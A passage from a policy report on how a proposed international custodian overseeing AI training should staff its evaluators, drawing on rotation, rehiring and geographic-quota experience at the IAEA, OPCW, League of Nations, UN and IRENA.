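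These results are little evidence about the effects of making people leave an organization. Abbink's officials kept their posts for all 30 rounds, and only the firms they were paired with changed. A custodian could do the same with permanent staff by giving each request to different evaluators. Under a limit like the IAEA's, an evaluator might handle the same company's requests for seven years, much like the fixed pairs in which bribery was common. The experiments also left out the disadvantages of rotation, as Abbink acknowledged.

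A custodian could get most of the effect of rotation by drawing lots. If it had twelve evaluators and picked two at random for each request, a company that had bribed one of them would get that person one time in six, and a company that had bribed two would get both one time in 66. The draw works only if enough people can judge each kind of request, because a company would soon know all the specialists in a subject that had only three.

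Auditors and bank examiners work under rules closer to the laboratory version. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand it over after five years but can stay in the profession. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, although member states can allow longer. American bank supervisors move lead examiners from one bank to another. The rules for auditors followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the financial crisis of 2008, so it would be hard to attribute any later improvement to them, for the reason Abbink gave about bribery. They do show that regulators worried about familiarity can end a working relationship and still let the people involved continue their careers.

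### The next employer

The case against rotation is that a person who must soon find another job has a reason to please whoever might offer it. Diplomats were already having this argument at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, where some wanted the League of Nations to have a secretariat of national delegations, with each government paying and directing its own people. *The international civil service* (Tavadian, 2024) describes how Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, instead won approval for a staff who answered only to him. The League's Council adopted this principle in 1920, on the basis of a report that also barred staff from accepting honours or decorations for anything they did while in office, since these too could weaken an official's allegiance.

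The Noblemaire report of 1921 warned the League of Nations against recruiting mainly from national civil services, because those recruits might always be thinking of promotion at home and be tempted to take their own country's side.

By the late 1920s the League's senior staff were serving on seven-year contracts, the same length as the IAEA's normal maximum, with no certainty of renewal and no pension. Some of the best were leaving, and in 1930 a committee of thirteen reviewed their conditions and split. A minority led by the Italian and German members wanted to keep contracts short in the higher ranks, so that new staff would keep arriving who knew current opinion in their national capitals. The IAEA's argument about fresh knowledge is similar, but the minority was concerned with political opinion.

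Their opponents granted that the idea might work if recruits came from private life. But most came from government service, and anyone who hoped to return there after seven years would take care to stay in favour. An Italian decree of 1927 had given them grounds for suspicion. It required Italians to have their government's consent to hold an international post, and the government could withdraw that consent without giving a reason. The Spectator's *The League Secretariat* accused the minority of seeking to destroy "the whole principle of the international civil service". The delegates who debated the question at the League's Assembly voted 30 to 8, with four abstentions, to give long-term contracts to officials just below director, while directors and their superiors stayed on seven-year terms. The Secretary-General could end a long-term contract at any time for sufficient cause.

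The commission that prepared the UN's first rules took the same view in 1945. It did not expect staff to put the international interest first if they were "merely detached temporarily from national administrations and dependent upon them for their future". Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN's second Secretary-General, quoted this in a lecture at Oxford in May 1961, when the principle was again under attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three officials, one for each bloc, and had told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that "there are no neutral men". Some governments also wanted most UN staff to be officials on loan for a fixed term. Hammarskjöld did not name these governments, but the Soviet Union was plainly one of them, since it lent its nationals to the UN for a few years at a time.

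Hammarskjöld (1961), in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, replied that the terms and duration of an appointment can put national pressure on an official. Someone on loan for a year or two is in a different position, psychologically and politically, from a permanent official who plans no further career at home. Hammarskjöld accepted officials on loan, especially for technical and diplomatic work, but thought the secretariat would come under serious strain if they made up more than about a third of it. In 2011 about 60% of the IAEA's Professional staff had no long-term appointment. The comparison is loose because many IAEA specialists resign from their old jobs and have no post to return to, though they still have to find a new one.

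Hammarskjöld responded to Khrushchev's remark by accepting that officials have sympathies and ideals. He held that they must know their own leanings and keep them out of their decisions, as judges do. Officials on short contracts can also meet this standard of conduct, but the argument for long contracts is that they make it easier to meet.

Hammarskjöld offered no measurements, and he was defending his office against attacks over the UN's operation in the Congo. The lecture also shows that long service does not fully protect staff. In 1952 and 1953, American authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of US citizens on the UN staff, even though permanent appointments were the norm in the secretariat. A government can put pressure on its nationals through their passports, families and reputations, whatever contract they hold. According to Hammarskjöld, the staff's protection came from the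 Secretary-General's refusal to dismiss anyone on a government's bare suspicion, because doing so would have meant taking instructions from that government.

### When the next employer is an AI company

A League official who worried about the future usually had one government to please. A custodian's evaluator would have a handful of likely future employers, all paying far more than the custodian, and most of them would be applying for the custodian's approval. Almost any request the evaluator handled would affect a possible future employer or that employer's competitor.

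Rotation also would not make the two sides strangers, which is how it reduced bribery in the laboratory. The same companies would deal with the custodian for decades, and its staff would see which of their former colleagues got good jobs. If cooperative evaluators regularly did well, current evaluators would learn that cooperation is rewarded, without any company making an improper offer. A company that failed to reward a helpful evaluator would lose credibility with the others, so evaluators would have some reason to trust even its unspoken promises.

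The incentive could instead make ambitious staff stricter, because a company may prefer to hire the evaluator who found the flaw in its last request and so showed skill at the job. But hiring that person would also give the company knowledge of how the custodian detects disguised work. If the custodian had 70 evaluators and a strict seven-year limit, about ten would enter the job market every year, and even the honest ones would know which checks are weak.

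Career contracts don't stop officials from leaving for companies either, since anyone can resign. But a rotation limit forces officials to leave. Someone content with the work and the pension can ignore a company's recruiters for twenty years under a career contract, but needs another job by the end of a seven-year limit. Officials with other good options depend least on a company's offer, so a cryptographer who can return to a university chair is less exposed than an evaluator whose only marketable skill is knowing how frontier models are trained.

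A rotation limit therefore protects against some of the four dangers better than others. It is a reasonable remedy for entrenchment if exceptions are rare. It does little about officials' ties to their own governments and could strengthen them. It shortens the access of a foreign intelligence service's agent but gives the service new staff to approach. It may well do more harm than good against capture by companies unless the custodian also controls what happens after officials leave.

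### Waiting periods, return posts and single terms

The usual remedy is a waiting period, during which former officials may not work for anyone they supervised. In the United States, a senior bank examiner has to wait a year before taking a paid position at a bank they recently oversaw. The delay itself reduces the reward only a little, since at a discount rate of 10% a year, a two-year wait makes a job offer worth about 17% less. Uncertainty reduces it more, because the company can't safely put its promise in writing, its plans may change during the wait, and an evaluator who has been away from frontier training for two years is much less useful to it.

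That loss of value also affects honest evaluators and could deter good candidates. The custodian could pay people while they wait. Two years on full salary after seven years of service would add about 29% to salary costs, but would remove the pressure to find a job before leaving.

A custodian could enforce a waiting period more easily than most international bodies because companies would repeatedly need licences from it. It would have little hold over a former employee in another country, but it could make each licence conditional on the applicant not having hired or paid any former staff member within the waiting period, whether directly or through a contractor or investor. A company that broke this condition to hire one person would risk losing its computing power.

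Guaranteed return posts address the fear of unemployment instead. A laboratory or university promises before the official leaves that it will take them back, so the official doesn't need to impress potential employers. If the guarantee comes from a ministry, though, it recreates the dependence that the UN's founders warned about in 1945. A guarantor has more influence over the official if it can withdraw the offer, so a university that has signed a contract fixing the post and salary has less influence than a ministry that has only promised to look kindly on a returning official. Even a university may be a poor guarantor if AI companies fund the department the official would return to.

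A long, non-renewable term removes a different source of pressure, the need to please whoever decides on renewal. Judges of the International Criminal Court serve nine years and cannot be re-elected, so they cannot earn another term by pleasing the states that elected them. IAEA specialists, by contrast, depend on a series of renewals. A custodian could keep a seven-year maximum but avoid renewals by offering a single seven-year contract with a probationary first year. It would then need good grounds to remove a weak performer early, but its staff would be harder to intimidate.

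The length of the term matters as well. The governments that drafted the UN Charter rejected a three-year term for the Secretary-General because, as Hammarskjöld recalled, such a short term might impair the holder's independence. If people start looking for work two years before they leave, the search takes up 29% of a seven-year term and 14% of a fourteen-year one. A key-holder appointed at 53 for twelve years would retire at the end and might not need another employer. But twelve years is long enough to become entrenched, so the custodian would still have to train deputies and enforce regular absences.

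None of these arrangements would stop a foreign intelligence service from recruiting someone who needs money or fears exposure. Guarding against this requires background checks before appointment and during service, which international organizations find difficult. The UN had no investigators comparable to those of national governments, so it relied on governments for information about candidates, though according to Hammarskjöld it reserved the final decision for itself. A custodian in the same position would depend on a candidate's home government for information about whether the candidate could be trusted, even though that government might itself be trying to control the post.

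## What rotation costs in expertise and institutional memory

A limit on length of service may make a custodian more independent, but it also removes staff who have only recently become good at their jobs. How much the custodian loses depends on what they know and whether a successor could learn it elsewhere.

### What leaves with an official

Some of an official's skills come from an earlier career. An evaluator who used to train frontier models can read a company's code and tell whether a planned training run makes sense. These skills go out of date quickly, and rotation keeps the staff's skills current by replacing officials with people who left the field more recently.

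Other skills can only be learned on the job. AI companies have no reason to teach anybody how to examine a sealed enclosure for tampering, or how to write a finding that two rival governments will both accept. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a similar difficulty at the IAEA. New safeguards staff had advanced degrees and work experience but still needed training and mentoring because the agency's work was so specialized. An organization has to repeat this training each time someone leaves and is replaced.

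Officials also remember past cases. Suppose a company's monitoring data has a six-hour gap, which the company blames on a power failure. The evaluator has doubts but accepts the explanation and records it without mentioning them. If another gap appears four years later, an evaluator who remembers the first one will ask harder questions. A newcomer might find the earlier gap in the files, but would have to think of looking for it, and would not learn about the doubts.

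Under a strict limit, staff who hold this knowledge leave on a fixed schedule. If the staff include equal numbers at every stage of service, the chance that an official who worked on a case is still there *t* years later is (*T* − *t*)/*T*, where *T* is the number of years that everyone serves. For a five-year-old case, the chance is 29% under a seven-year limit and 80% with 25-year careers. If two evaluators work on each case, the chance that at least one remains after five years rises to 49% under the limit and 96% with long careers. But after seven years, nobody who worked on the case remains under the seven-year limit, however many people were assigned to it.

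### How often a post has a capable occupant

Similar arithmetic shows what rotation does to skills that people learn on the job. Suppose everyone serves *T* years and takes *r* years to become fully capable, and each post then stands empty for *v* years before a successor arrives. One cycle lasts *T* + *v* years, and the occupant is fully capable for *T* − *r* of them. The share of posts with a fully capable occupant at any time is therefore:

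(*T* − *r*) / (*T* + *v*)

The GAO's report gives rough figures for the IAEA. Agency officials told the auditors that inspectors, technicians and engineers usually needed one to two years to become fully capable, and the agency took six months on average to hire someone. These figures are two decades old and rest partly on officials' impressions. A custodian's staff might learn faster or more slowly, depending on the job, so the table includes a range of learning times, with the vacancy fixed at six months.

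| Years of service | Six months to learn the job | Eighteen months | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 43% | 0% |
| 5 | 82% | 64% | 36% |
| 7 | 87% | 73% | 53% |
| 14 | 93% | 86% | 76% |
| 25 | 96% | 92% | 86% |

If a job takes eighteen months to learn, extending service from three years to seven raises the share of time the post has a fully capable occupant by 30 percentage points. Extending it to fourteen years adds another 13 points, and going from fourteen years to 25 adds only six. Very short contracts are therefore much more damaging than a seven-year limit, and a term of about fourteen years provides most of the benefit of a full career. The losses are greatest in jobs that take longest to learn. Under a seven-year limit, a post that takes three years to master would lack a fully capable occupant almost half the time.

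The formula assumes that learners contribute nothing until their training ends and are fully competent from then on, which overstates the loss when people contribute from their first month. It also leaves out the time that experienced colleagues spend teaching them, which understates the loss. Finally, it omits what a newcomer knows that the predecessor didn't, so it measures only the expertise lost through rotation.

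Early resignations lower the share further. If one recruit in five leaves after two years, having been fully capable for six months, the share under a seven-year limit drops from 73% to 69%. It drops by the same amount if everyone leaves a year early. A limit is likely to cause such departures, since people who must leave by a fixed date will often take a good job when it comes up.

A custodian could recover some of the loss without changing the limit. Filling every post as soon as it falls vacant would raise the share of time a post has a capable occupant from 73% to 79%. Halving the learning time would raise it to 83%, so better training would help more than faster hiring. The custodian could also recruit successors eighteen months early to learn beside the people they will replace. Every post would then always have a capable occupant, but the salary bill would be 27% higher under a seven-year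 limit. The same arrangement would add 6% to the bill with 25-year careers and double it with three-year contracts.

Rotation ought to make early recruitment easy, because an organization knows years ahead when each contract must end. But the GAO found that the IAEA often hired a new inspector or support worker only after the post was empty, and that one senior technician post for analysing environmental samples took more than two years to fill. In 2008, drafting a vacancy notice took 18 weeks on average, and another 45 weeks passed between the advertisement and approval of the appointment. By 2011 the agency had cut these times to 15 and 23 weeks, according to Zhang and Inomata. Even then, a manager who started only after a departure would have left the post empty for about nine months.

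Some years could also fall far below the 73% average. A new custodian would have to hire most of its staff at about the same time. If all 70 of its evaluators started together and served exactly seven years, they would also leave together. Under the same assumptions about learning and vacancies, the custodian would then have no fully capable evaluators for two years, and this would happen again seven and a half years later. It could avoid this by giving its first recruits terms of different lengths, some shorter than seven years and some longer, so that about a seventh of the staff left each year.

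### Retirements and poor handovers at the IAEA

The GAO warned in 2005 that the IAEA was about to lose much of its safeguards expertise, mainly because of compulsory retirement rather than rotation. About half of the safeguards department's senior inspectors and top managers (38 of 75) were due to retire within five years. Several were specialists in uranium enrichment, at a time when the agency needed more such specialists to look for secret programmes. The retirement age was 62 for people hired since 1990 and 60 for those hired earlier. One official forced out by age had worked at the agency for 25 years and had headed a section in each of the department's three inspection divisions.

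That case is still relevant to rotation, because someone with 25 years' service had presumably been granted an exception to the normal limit. Such exceptions preserve knowledge for a time, but they concentrate it in a small group. If the members of that group are close in age, they will retire within a few years of each other, and the organization will lose that knowledge. US officials worried that the IAEA's senior inspectors would retire before they had time to teach their successors.

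The IAEA generally refused to make exceptions to its age limit, even for rare skills. In 2003 it asked the United States for an expert in analysing environmental samples, then would not hire the candidate because he was 62. The US government instead employed him as a part-time consultant to the agency, which cost more and meant that the IAEA got his expertise from an employee of a member state.

Seven years after the GAO's report, staff told Zhang and Inomata in interviews that some key officials had left without preparing the information their successors needed. This had seriously disrupted the work of their divisions, destroyed institutional memory and sometimes harmed the agency's reputation with its partners. The inspectors did not count such cases or separate officials who left because of rotation from those who retired or resigned, so it is unclear how often rotation was responsible.

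The IAEA was already trying to manage its institutional knowledge better. It had set up a cross-departmental group in 2011, adopted a policy in 2012, and was working on its procedures for departing staff. But in 2010 it spent only 0.38% of its regular budget on training, compared with about 1% at many other UN organizations, even though it expected an unusually large number of new staff in the following years.

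Better procedures alone may not be enough, because officials near the end of a contract are busy looking for work, and their notes will mostly help a stranger after they have left. Those hoping for an exception to the rotation limit have even more reason to write little down, since the case for keeping them rests on how hard they would be to replace. A custodian could test a handover before relying on it, for example by having a deputy replace a set of key shares using only the written instructions while the usual engineer watches without helping.

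### Why two cost estimates disagree

The IAEA and IRENA have each tried to estimate the financial cost of rotation, and they reached opposite conclusions. The IAEA's secretariat compared one official serving fourteen years with two serving seven years each. Zhang and Inomata report that using two officials adds EUR 74,000 in costs but saves EUR 150,000, a net saving of EUR 76,000 per post.

IRENA compared what its 111 Professional staff would cost over ten years under its existing limit on length of service and under the Director-General's proposal for longer service. They would cost $186.5 million under the limit and $182.2 million under the proposal, a saving of about $4.2 million, or $38,000 per post.

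Most of this disagreement comes from how long each calculation assumes the replacement will serve. Replacing an official costs money at once, in grants for moving and settling in, payment for unused leave and administrative work. The savings build up slowly, because international pay rises in steps with length of service, and a newcomer who starts near the bottom of a grade is cheaper each year than a colleague who has been there for a decade. Zhang and Inomata don't break down the IAEA's EUR 150,000, but these pay steps are its most likely source.

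IRENA's totals allow the cost of turnover to be separated from the savings on newcomers' pay. The agency put the cost of departures and arrivals under the existing limit at $11.5 million, or about $104,000 for each of the 111 posts. Without that cost, the limit would be the cheaper policy by up to $7.2 million, because newcomers earn less. But IRENA assumed that all its Professional staff would receive a four-year extension agreed in 2017, so most departures would come between 2026 and 2030. Replacements account for only 31% of the spending under the limit, which suggests that they serve about three of the ten years. The limit would therefore save up to $21,000 in pay for each year that a replacement serves.

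| | IAEA | IRENA, Professional staff |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 14 years | 10 years |
| Cost of one replacement | EUR 74,000 | About $104,000 |
| Pay saved per year of a replacement's service | About EUR 21,000 | Up to $21,000 |
| Replacement's service within the period | 7 years | About 3 years |
| Effect of rotation per post | Saves EUR 76,000 | Costs $38,000 |

The two organizations had similar costs, but IRENA counted the full cost of replacing nearly everyone and only the first few years of savings. If it had followed the replacements for seven years, its own figures would probably have shown rotation saving a few tens of thousands of dollars per post. On these numbers, a replacement has to stay for roughly three and a half to five years before their lower pay covers the cost of the change. IRENA's management was using the estimate to argue for longer service, which is another reason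 to be careful with its choice of period.

IRENA's figures for support staff fit this explanation. These local hires cost little to replace, so pay steps outweigh the savings from keeping them. IRENA calculated that letting its 40 General Service staff stay until retirement would cost $2.3 million more over the decade than making them leave. This reduced the net saving from letting all staff stay to about $1.9 million.

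Both calculations leave out the work that an organization loses while newcomers learn. A Professional at IRENA costs about $164,000 a year on average. If a newcomer does half as much useful work as an experienced official for the first eighteen months, the organization loses about $123,000 of work each time it replaces someone. That would more than cancel the IAEA's saving. The IRENA paper cites a consultancy's estimate that replacing someone can cost up to 150% of a year's salary, including lost productivity, but its own calculation covers only grants, leave, allowances and administration.

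Neither organization put a value on two benefits of rotation, newer technical skills and protection against entrenchment. They also ignored the harm from mistakes, which for a custodian may matter more than anything in the table. An inexperienced evaluator who approves a dangerous training run could do harm that far outweighs any saving on salaries. The estimates are useful mainly for showing that the direct cost of rotation is too close to zero to be a good reason for adopting or rejecting a limit.

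### How the OPCW loosened its limit

The OPCW has come closer than the IAEA to enforcing a seven-year limit on its inspectors, but its member states have made exceptions to it for more than a decade. They adopted the limit in July 1999, when they declared the OPCW a non-career organization. The organization had opened only two years earlier, so many of its staff had probably joined at about the same time and would have reached the limit together.

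The OPCW (2003) therefore spread out departures by setting a target of one-seventh turnover a year. To reach this rate, the Director-General could let some staff go before seven years and keep others longer, because member states did not want to put the organization's finances or operations at risk. Their worry about finances makes sense even if rotation saves money in the long run, since a mass departure would concentrate moving costs in a year or two.

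The power to keep staff beyond the limit was meant to expire on 1 January 2009. On that date, no more than a tenth of the staff who had been subject to the limit in July 1999 could still be employed there. By the end of 2009, nobody subject to the limit was to remain after more than seven years' service.

Within five years of that date, the member states made a new exception. They had agreed in 2013 that the secretariat must maintain its expertise in chemical weapons, which few people can acquire elsewhere as countries destroy their stocks. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014) allowed the Director-General to bring back former inspectors for up to three years after at least one year away. Rehired inspectors could make up no more than 20% of the total, and could be hired only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience was available. The decision called this an exceptional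 measure that set no precedent for other staff, and it required a review in 2017.

The member states renewed the measure in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) called it a "critical operational requirement". In 2023, 35 inspectors had reached the end of their normal service, and 21 of them led inspection teams. Their potential replacements were short of experience because the COVID-19 pandemic had reduced the number of inspections on which they could learn. Under a career system, the team leaders could have stayed for another year or two while their juniors caught up.

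Rehiring brings back the skills and memory that rotation removes, but it can delay the training of a new generation, because each returning team leader takes an opportunity from someone who needs to learn the role. To limit this, the 2024 decision requires managers to consider promoting existing staff first, and returning inspectors are expected to mentor colleagues and add to the technical databases. However, the text now requires only "a break in service" of unspecified length, whereas the minimum used to be one year.

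Other staff had no such exception until 2023, when the member states asked two ambassadors, Susannah Gordon of New Zealand and Elizabeth Ward Neiman of Panama, to find a compromise. Their *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) states that the vast majority of delegations supported a modest change. Delegations could agree to let a few serving staff stay longer, but not to rehire those who had left. Opponents feared that rehiring would further disadvantage regions that already had too few people in the secretariat.

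The resulting decision created the one-year extensions, for at most ten posts. To qualify, OPCW staff must show the highest excellence in "knowledge management" as well as in conduct and performance. The IAEA's rule on long-term appointments has no such condition. The requirement should discourage staff from hoarding knowledge to win an extension, provided managers check what candidates have written down and taught to others.

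New Zealand tried again in November 2024, this time with Mexico, and the objection about under-represented regions came up again. Former staff come from the countries the OPCW used to hire from, so a region with few nationals in the secretariat ten years ago will have few candidates for rehiring now. Each person who returns also fills a post that might have gone to someone from that region.

In *Statement of H.E. Ambassador Salima Abdelhak*, Algeria's ambassador acknowledged the concern but argued that the OPCW could use rehiring to bring back qualified people from unrepresented regions (Abdelhak, 2024). This could help a region whose nationals had served and then reached the limit, since rotation may have left it unrepresented, but it would do nothing for a country that had never had anyone on the staff. Whether rehiring helps or harms the geographical balance therefore depends largely on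 whom the Director-General chooses, and the rule allows wide discretion.

The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, approved general rehiring in March 2025. The proposal originally covered six posts, but the Council raised the number to twenty, mainly because of Syria, as Abdelhak explained in *Statement of H.E. Ambassador Salima Abdelhak* (2025). The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 had given the OPCW a new chance to resolve old questions about the country's chemical weapons. This work required specific skills and knowledge that, in Abdelhak's words, "would take time to acquire".

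Under a strict limit, the officials who know a file can leave before it is closed, as the Syrian case shows. Ships carried Syria's declared chemicals out of the country in 2014. Any official under the limit who worked on that operation had joined by then, and so would normally have left by 2021. The extensions that began in 2023 came too late to keep them. When the investigation revived, the OPCW could regain their first-hand knowledge only by rehiring them or making some other special arrangement.

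The OPCW's general rehiring rules are more generous than its scheme for inspectors, since they allow a second seven-year term, for a possible total of fourteen years. Former staff must compete with other candidates and usually take a three-year break first, but the Director-General can waive the break when operations require it. An AI evaluator who returned after such a break might bring current technical skills, knowledge of the job and a memory of old cases, which no other recruit could offer. The evaluator might also have spent those three years earning a salary and making friends at a company under inspection.

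This is strong evidence that the member states thought the original limit did too much harm. They repeatedly voted to weaken the rule that made the OPCW a non-career organization, even as they kept reaffirming that it was one. The evidence is weaker on how much the quality of inspections suffered, because the decisions mention departures and lost experience but no inspections that failed or took longer as a result.

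The Director-General must report every year on how the tenure policy is working, including how the new exceptions affect the secretariat's performance. The Executive Council considered the report for 2024 in July 2025, and the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) lists no delegation statements on the subject. Such reports are a check on the exceptions only if member states use them to ask questions.

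The inspector scheme was due for review at the 2026 conference of member states. *Oman participates in Conference of States Parties* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that the conference opened in The Hague on 23 November. The first three years of contract extensions ended a week after the conference opened, and the Council now has to recommend whether to keep, change or end them. General rehiring comes up for review in 2027.

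## Geographic distribution of posts

The delegations that opposed rehiring at the OPCW feared it would upset regional balance, which matters in nearly every international secretariat. Member states expect to see their nationals on the staff and complain when they don't. For a compute custodian, spreading posts among nationalities could also improve security, because limiting how many key-holders come from one country would make it harder for that country's government to control approvals.

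### Quotas, targets and tie-breakers

Suppose two people apply to be evaluators at the custodian. The selection panel gives 85 points to the one whose country already has many staff there and 80 to the one whose country has none.

A quota reserves a fixed number of posts for a state or region. If this post is one of them, the candidate with 80 points gets it, and if nobody suitable from that region had applied, the post would stay empty. A tie-breaker lets nationality decide only between equally good candidates, so the candidate with 85 points wins. A target is a number that managers try to reach over many appointments. It doesn't decide this case, but a manager who is behind on it has a reason to ask whether five points is a real difference.

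The UN Charter puts merit first and then asks for due regard to geography, which is closest to a tie-breaker. In practice the UN also uses a target, the system of desirable ranges. Since 1948 it has calculated how many posts each member state should have, as a guide for recruitment, without assigning particular posts to anyone. The General Assembly reaffirmed in 1980 that no post should be the exclusive preserve of any state, as Blue Smoke's *Ringfencing and the General Assembly* (2023) recounts. Targets are easily confused with quotas, however. The Russian text of the UN's yearly staffing report, *Состав Секретариата* (2025), calls the ranges "desirable quotas".

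Missing the target does not affect the people managers appoint. According to *Geographical diversity*, an online manual, heads of UN departments pledged to fill at least half of the vacancies covered by the system with people from unrepresented or under-represented states. In 2024, 35 of the 104 outside recruits to these posts, or about a third, came from such states. Under a quota, the UN would have had to leave some of the other posts empty.

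### How the UN calculates a state's share

The UN starts with the number of posts that the system covers, rounded down to the nearest hundred. It divides 40% of them equally among the member states, 5% in proportion to population and 55% in proportion to contributions to the regular budget. If *B* is the number of posts, *N* the number of member states, *p* a state's share of the members' total population and *c* its share of the budget, the middle of its range is:

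*B* × (0.40/*N* + 0.05*p* + 0.55*c*)

From 1988 to 2023, the range extended above and below this midpoint by 15% or 4.8 posts, whichever was greater. The upper limit was never less than 14 posts. A state with fewer nationals than the lower limit was under-represented, and one with none was unrepresented.

At the end of 2017 there were 3,600 posts and 193 member states, so membership counted for 7.46 posts per state. For the United States, population added 7.81 and paying 22% of the budget added 435.60, for a midpoint of 450.87. Its range was 15% either side of that, or 383 to 519 posts. It had 360 nationals in these posts, so it was under-represented.

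Nauru, a Pacific island state with roughly 11,000 people, received almost nothing for population and 0.02 posts for contributing 0.001% of the budget. The midpoint of its range was 7.48 posts. Fifteen per cent of that is about one post, so the UN subtracted 4.8 instead, giving a lower limit of 3 after rounding. Adding 4.8 gave about 12, which the UN raised to 14, the minimum for an upper limit. Nauru had no nationals in these posts.

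| End of 2017 | Membership | Population | Contribution | Midpoint | Range | Actual staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.46 | 7.81 | 435.60 | 450.87 | 383–519 | 360 |
| Japan | 7.46 | 3.13 | 191.66 | 202.25 | 172–233 | 75 |
| India | 7.46 | 31.97 | 14.59 | 54.02 | 46–62 | 61 |
| Nauru | 7.46 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 7.48 | 3–14 | 0 |

The contribution factor favours rich states because the UN bases contributions mainly on national income. Japan had about a tenth of India's population, but its midpoint was nearly four times as high. The membership factor has the opposite effect and helps small states most. The United States paid 22% of the budget for 12.5% of the posts, while Nauru's share of the posts was about 200 times its share of the budget. Large, poor countries get the fewest posts relative to their population. India had 18% of the world's population but a midpoint of 1.5%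 of the posts.

These weights have no technical basis. Until 1962 the UN used contributions alone, and most proposals to change the present formula since 1988 have failed. In 2018 the UN tested several alternatives, including one that would have moved half the weight of contributions to a new factor for supplying troops and police. Under that formula, Ethiopia's range would have risen from 5–15 posts to 85–115, and Japan's would have fallen from 172–233 to 90–122. Differences this large make it easy for each government to work out which formula to support.

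A custodian that copied these weights could end up controlled by its main funders. If the United States and China paid the whole budget, as they would at first under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the contribution factor alone would give them 55% of the posts.

The formula also works poorly for a small organization. In a secretariat with 300 posts and 193 member states, the membership factor would give each state 0.6 of a post, or at most one national on the staff for about six years in every ten. A custodian would have to set targets by region or accept that most members would have no nationals on the staff at any given time.

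### Where representation stands

At the end of 2025, 65% of member states were within their desirable range, 12% were over-represented, 13% were under-represented and 10% had no nationals in the posts covered, according to UN-Habitat's *Recruitment, equitable geographical distribution and gender parity* (2026). Two years earlier, 53% were within range.

Most of that improvement probably came from a change in how the UN counts. In January 2024 it added about 1,300 posts to the system, many of them already occupied, and began updating the limits of the ranges every year. Until then it had used minimum figures calculated for 1988, when there were fewer posts and fewer member states. In 2018 the UN had estimated that updating the limits would bring 13 more states within range without any new appointments. Andorra became represented because the UN began to count an Andorran's post in a political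 mission. By the end of 2024 the number of states within range had risen from 103 to 123, even though a cash shortage had restricted hiring that year.

The largest shortfalls grew at the same time. The United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025) gives these figures for October 2024:

| State | Desirable range | Actual staff | Distance from range |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 413–558 | 152 | 261 below |
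| Japan | 204–276 | 84 | 120 below |
| United States | 543–734 | 435 | 108 below |
| Saudi Arabia | 36–54 | 5 | 31 below |
| Spain | 61–83 | 111 | 28 above |
| Italy | 87–117 | 161 | 44 above |
| Kenya | 5–22 | 88 | 66 above |

China's range had more than doubled since 2017, because the UN was counting more posts and China was paying a larger part of the budget, but the number of Chinese staff in these posts rose by only 65. Kenya, which has a major UN office in Nairobi, had four times as many staff as its upper limit allowed. A government can have a claim to posts under a formula even if few of its country's specialists apply for them. In February 2026 the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, was still concerned that so few people from unrepresented states applied, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026).

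The ranges also cover only about one job in seven in the Secretariat, and exclude language posts and those that donors fund voluntarily. In 2017 the United States had 859 Professional staff outside the ranges as well as the 360 inside them. A country can therefore count as under-represented while having more than 1,200 professionals in the Secretariat. A custodian concerned about national influence would need to count everyone with access to its systems, including experts on loan from governments.

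The IAEA measures staff shortfalls by region and compares them with each region's share of contributions to its regular budget. In June 2025 the Far East was short by 52 staff and North America by 31. North America would have needed about 14% of the posts to meet its benchmark, although the United States alone pays roughly a quarter of the budget, so the agency evidently doesn't allocate posts in direct proportion to contributions.

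This measure is a weak guide to the representation of poor countries, because a region can meet its benchmark even if many of its countries have no staff. Of the IAEA's 180 member states, 72 had no nationals among its regular Professional staff. The agency's recruitment missions are unlikely to change this, because the host country usually has to pay for them. In the two years to June 2025, the IAEA held missions, in person or online, for 15 countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America.

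### What studies of nationality have found

Government influence is easiest to see in senior appointments. In *Who Runs the International System*, Novosad and Werker studied the nationalities of the UN Secretariat's most senior officials over about sixty years. The most over-represented countries were small, rich democracies such as the Nordic states. Democracy, investment in diplomacy, and economic and military power all predicted how many senior posts a country held, even after the researchers allowed for differences in competence and integrity. Each country's share of senior posts changed slowly.

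The result for diplomacy suggests that governments can win posts by lobbying for them, but it may also reflect that a country with a large foreign service trains more people for international careers. Possible lobbying would still be a concern at a custodian, where governments would have much more at stake in each senior appointment.

Parizek and Stephen found a different trend among the wider staff in *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats*, which covers 35 UN system bodies from 1997 to 2015. Staffing came to reflect the distribution of the world's population more closely, mainly because powerful states lost some of their over-representation. The change was strongest in large organizations with a high public profile. The skills the work required still had a significant and stable influence on who was hired.

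Both findings can be true, because a powerful state may lose its share of ordinary staff while keeping its senior posts. Gains by emerging powers have also been uneven. In *The long march through the institutions*, Parizek and Stephen tracked the staff shares of Brazil, Russia, India and China at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the UN over two decades. They describe the gains at the IMF and WTO as modest in their summary for The Loop, *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations*.

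The General Assembly has tried to stop countries from monopolizing senior posts through a general rule that a compatriot should not succeed an official in such a post, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*. Yet French nationals led UN peacekeeping from 1997 into the 2020s. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) reports on 31 people appointed to lead ten important UN bodies between 2007 and mid-2024. Researchers classified 20 of them as white, and none of the others came from Southeast Asia or Latin America. A custodian could meet a target for its whole staff and still have nationals of one country running evaluation, so it would need to check the balance in each kind of job.

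Recruitment figures also raise a question about fairness. From 2019 to 2023, the UN selected about one in 105 applicants from the group that includes Western Europe and North America, and one in 235 from Africa. Differences in experience could explain much of that gap, but they explain less at the last stage, where managers choose among candidates a panel has already recommended. At that stage, the UN selected 34% of the Western candidates and 26% of the African ones. Possible reasons include prejudice and the geographical policy itself, which counts against applicants from over-represented African states such as Kenya.

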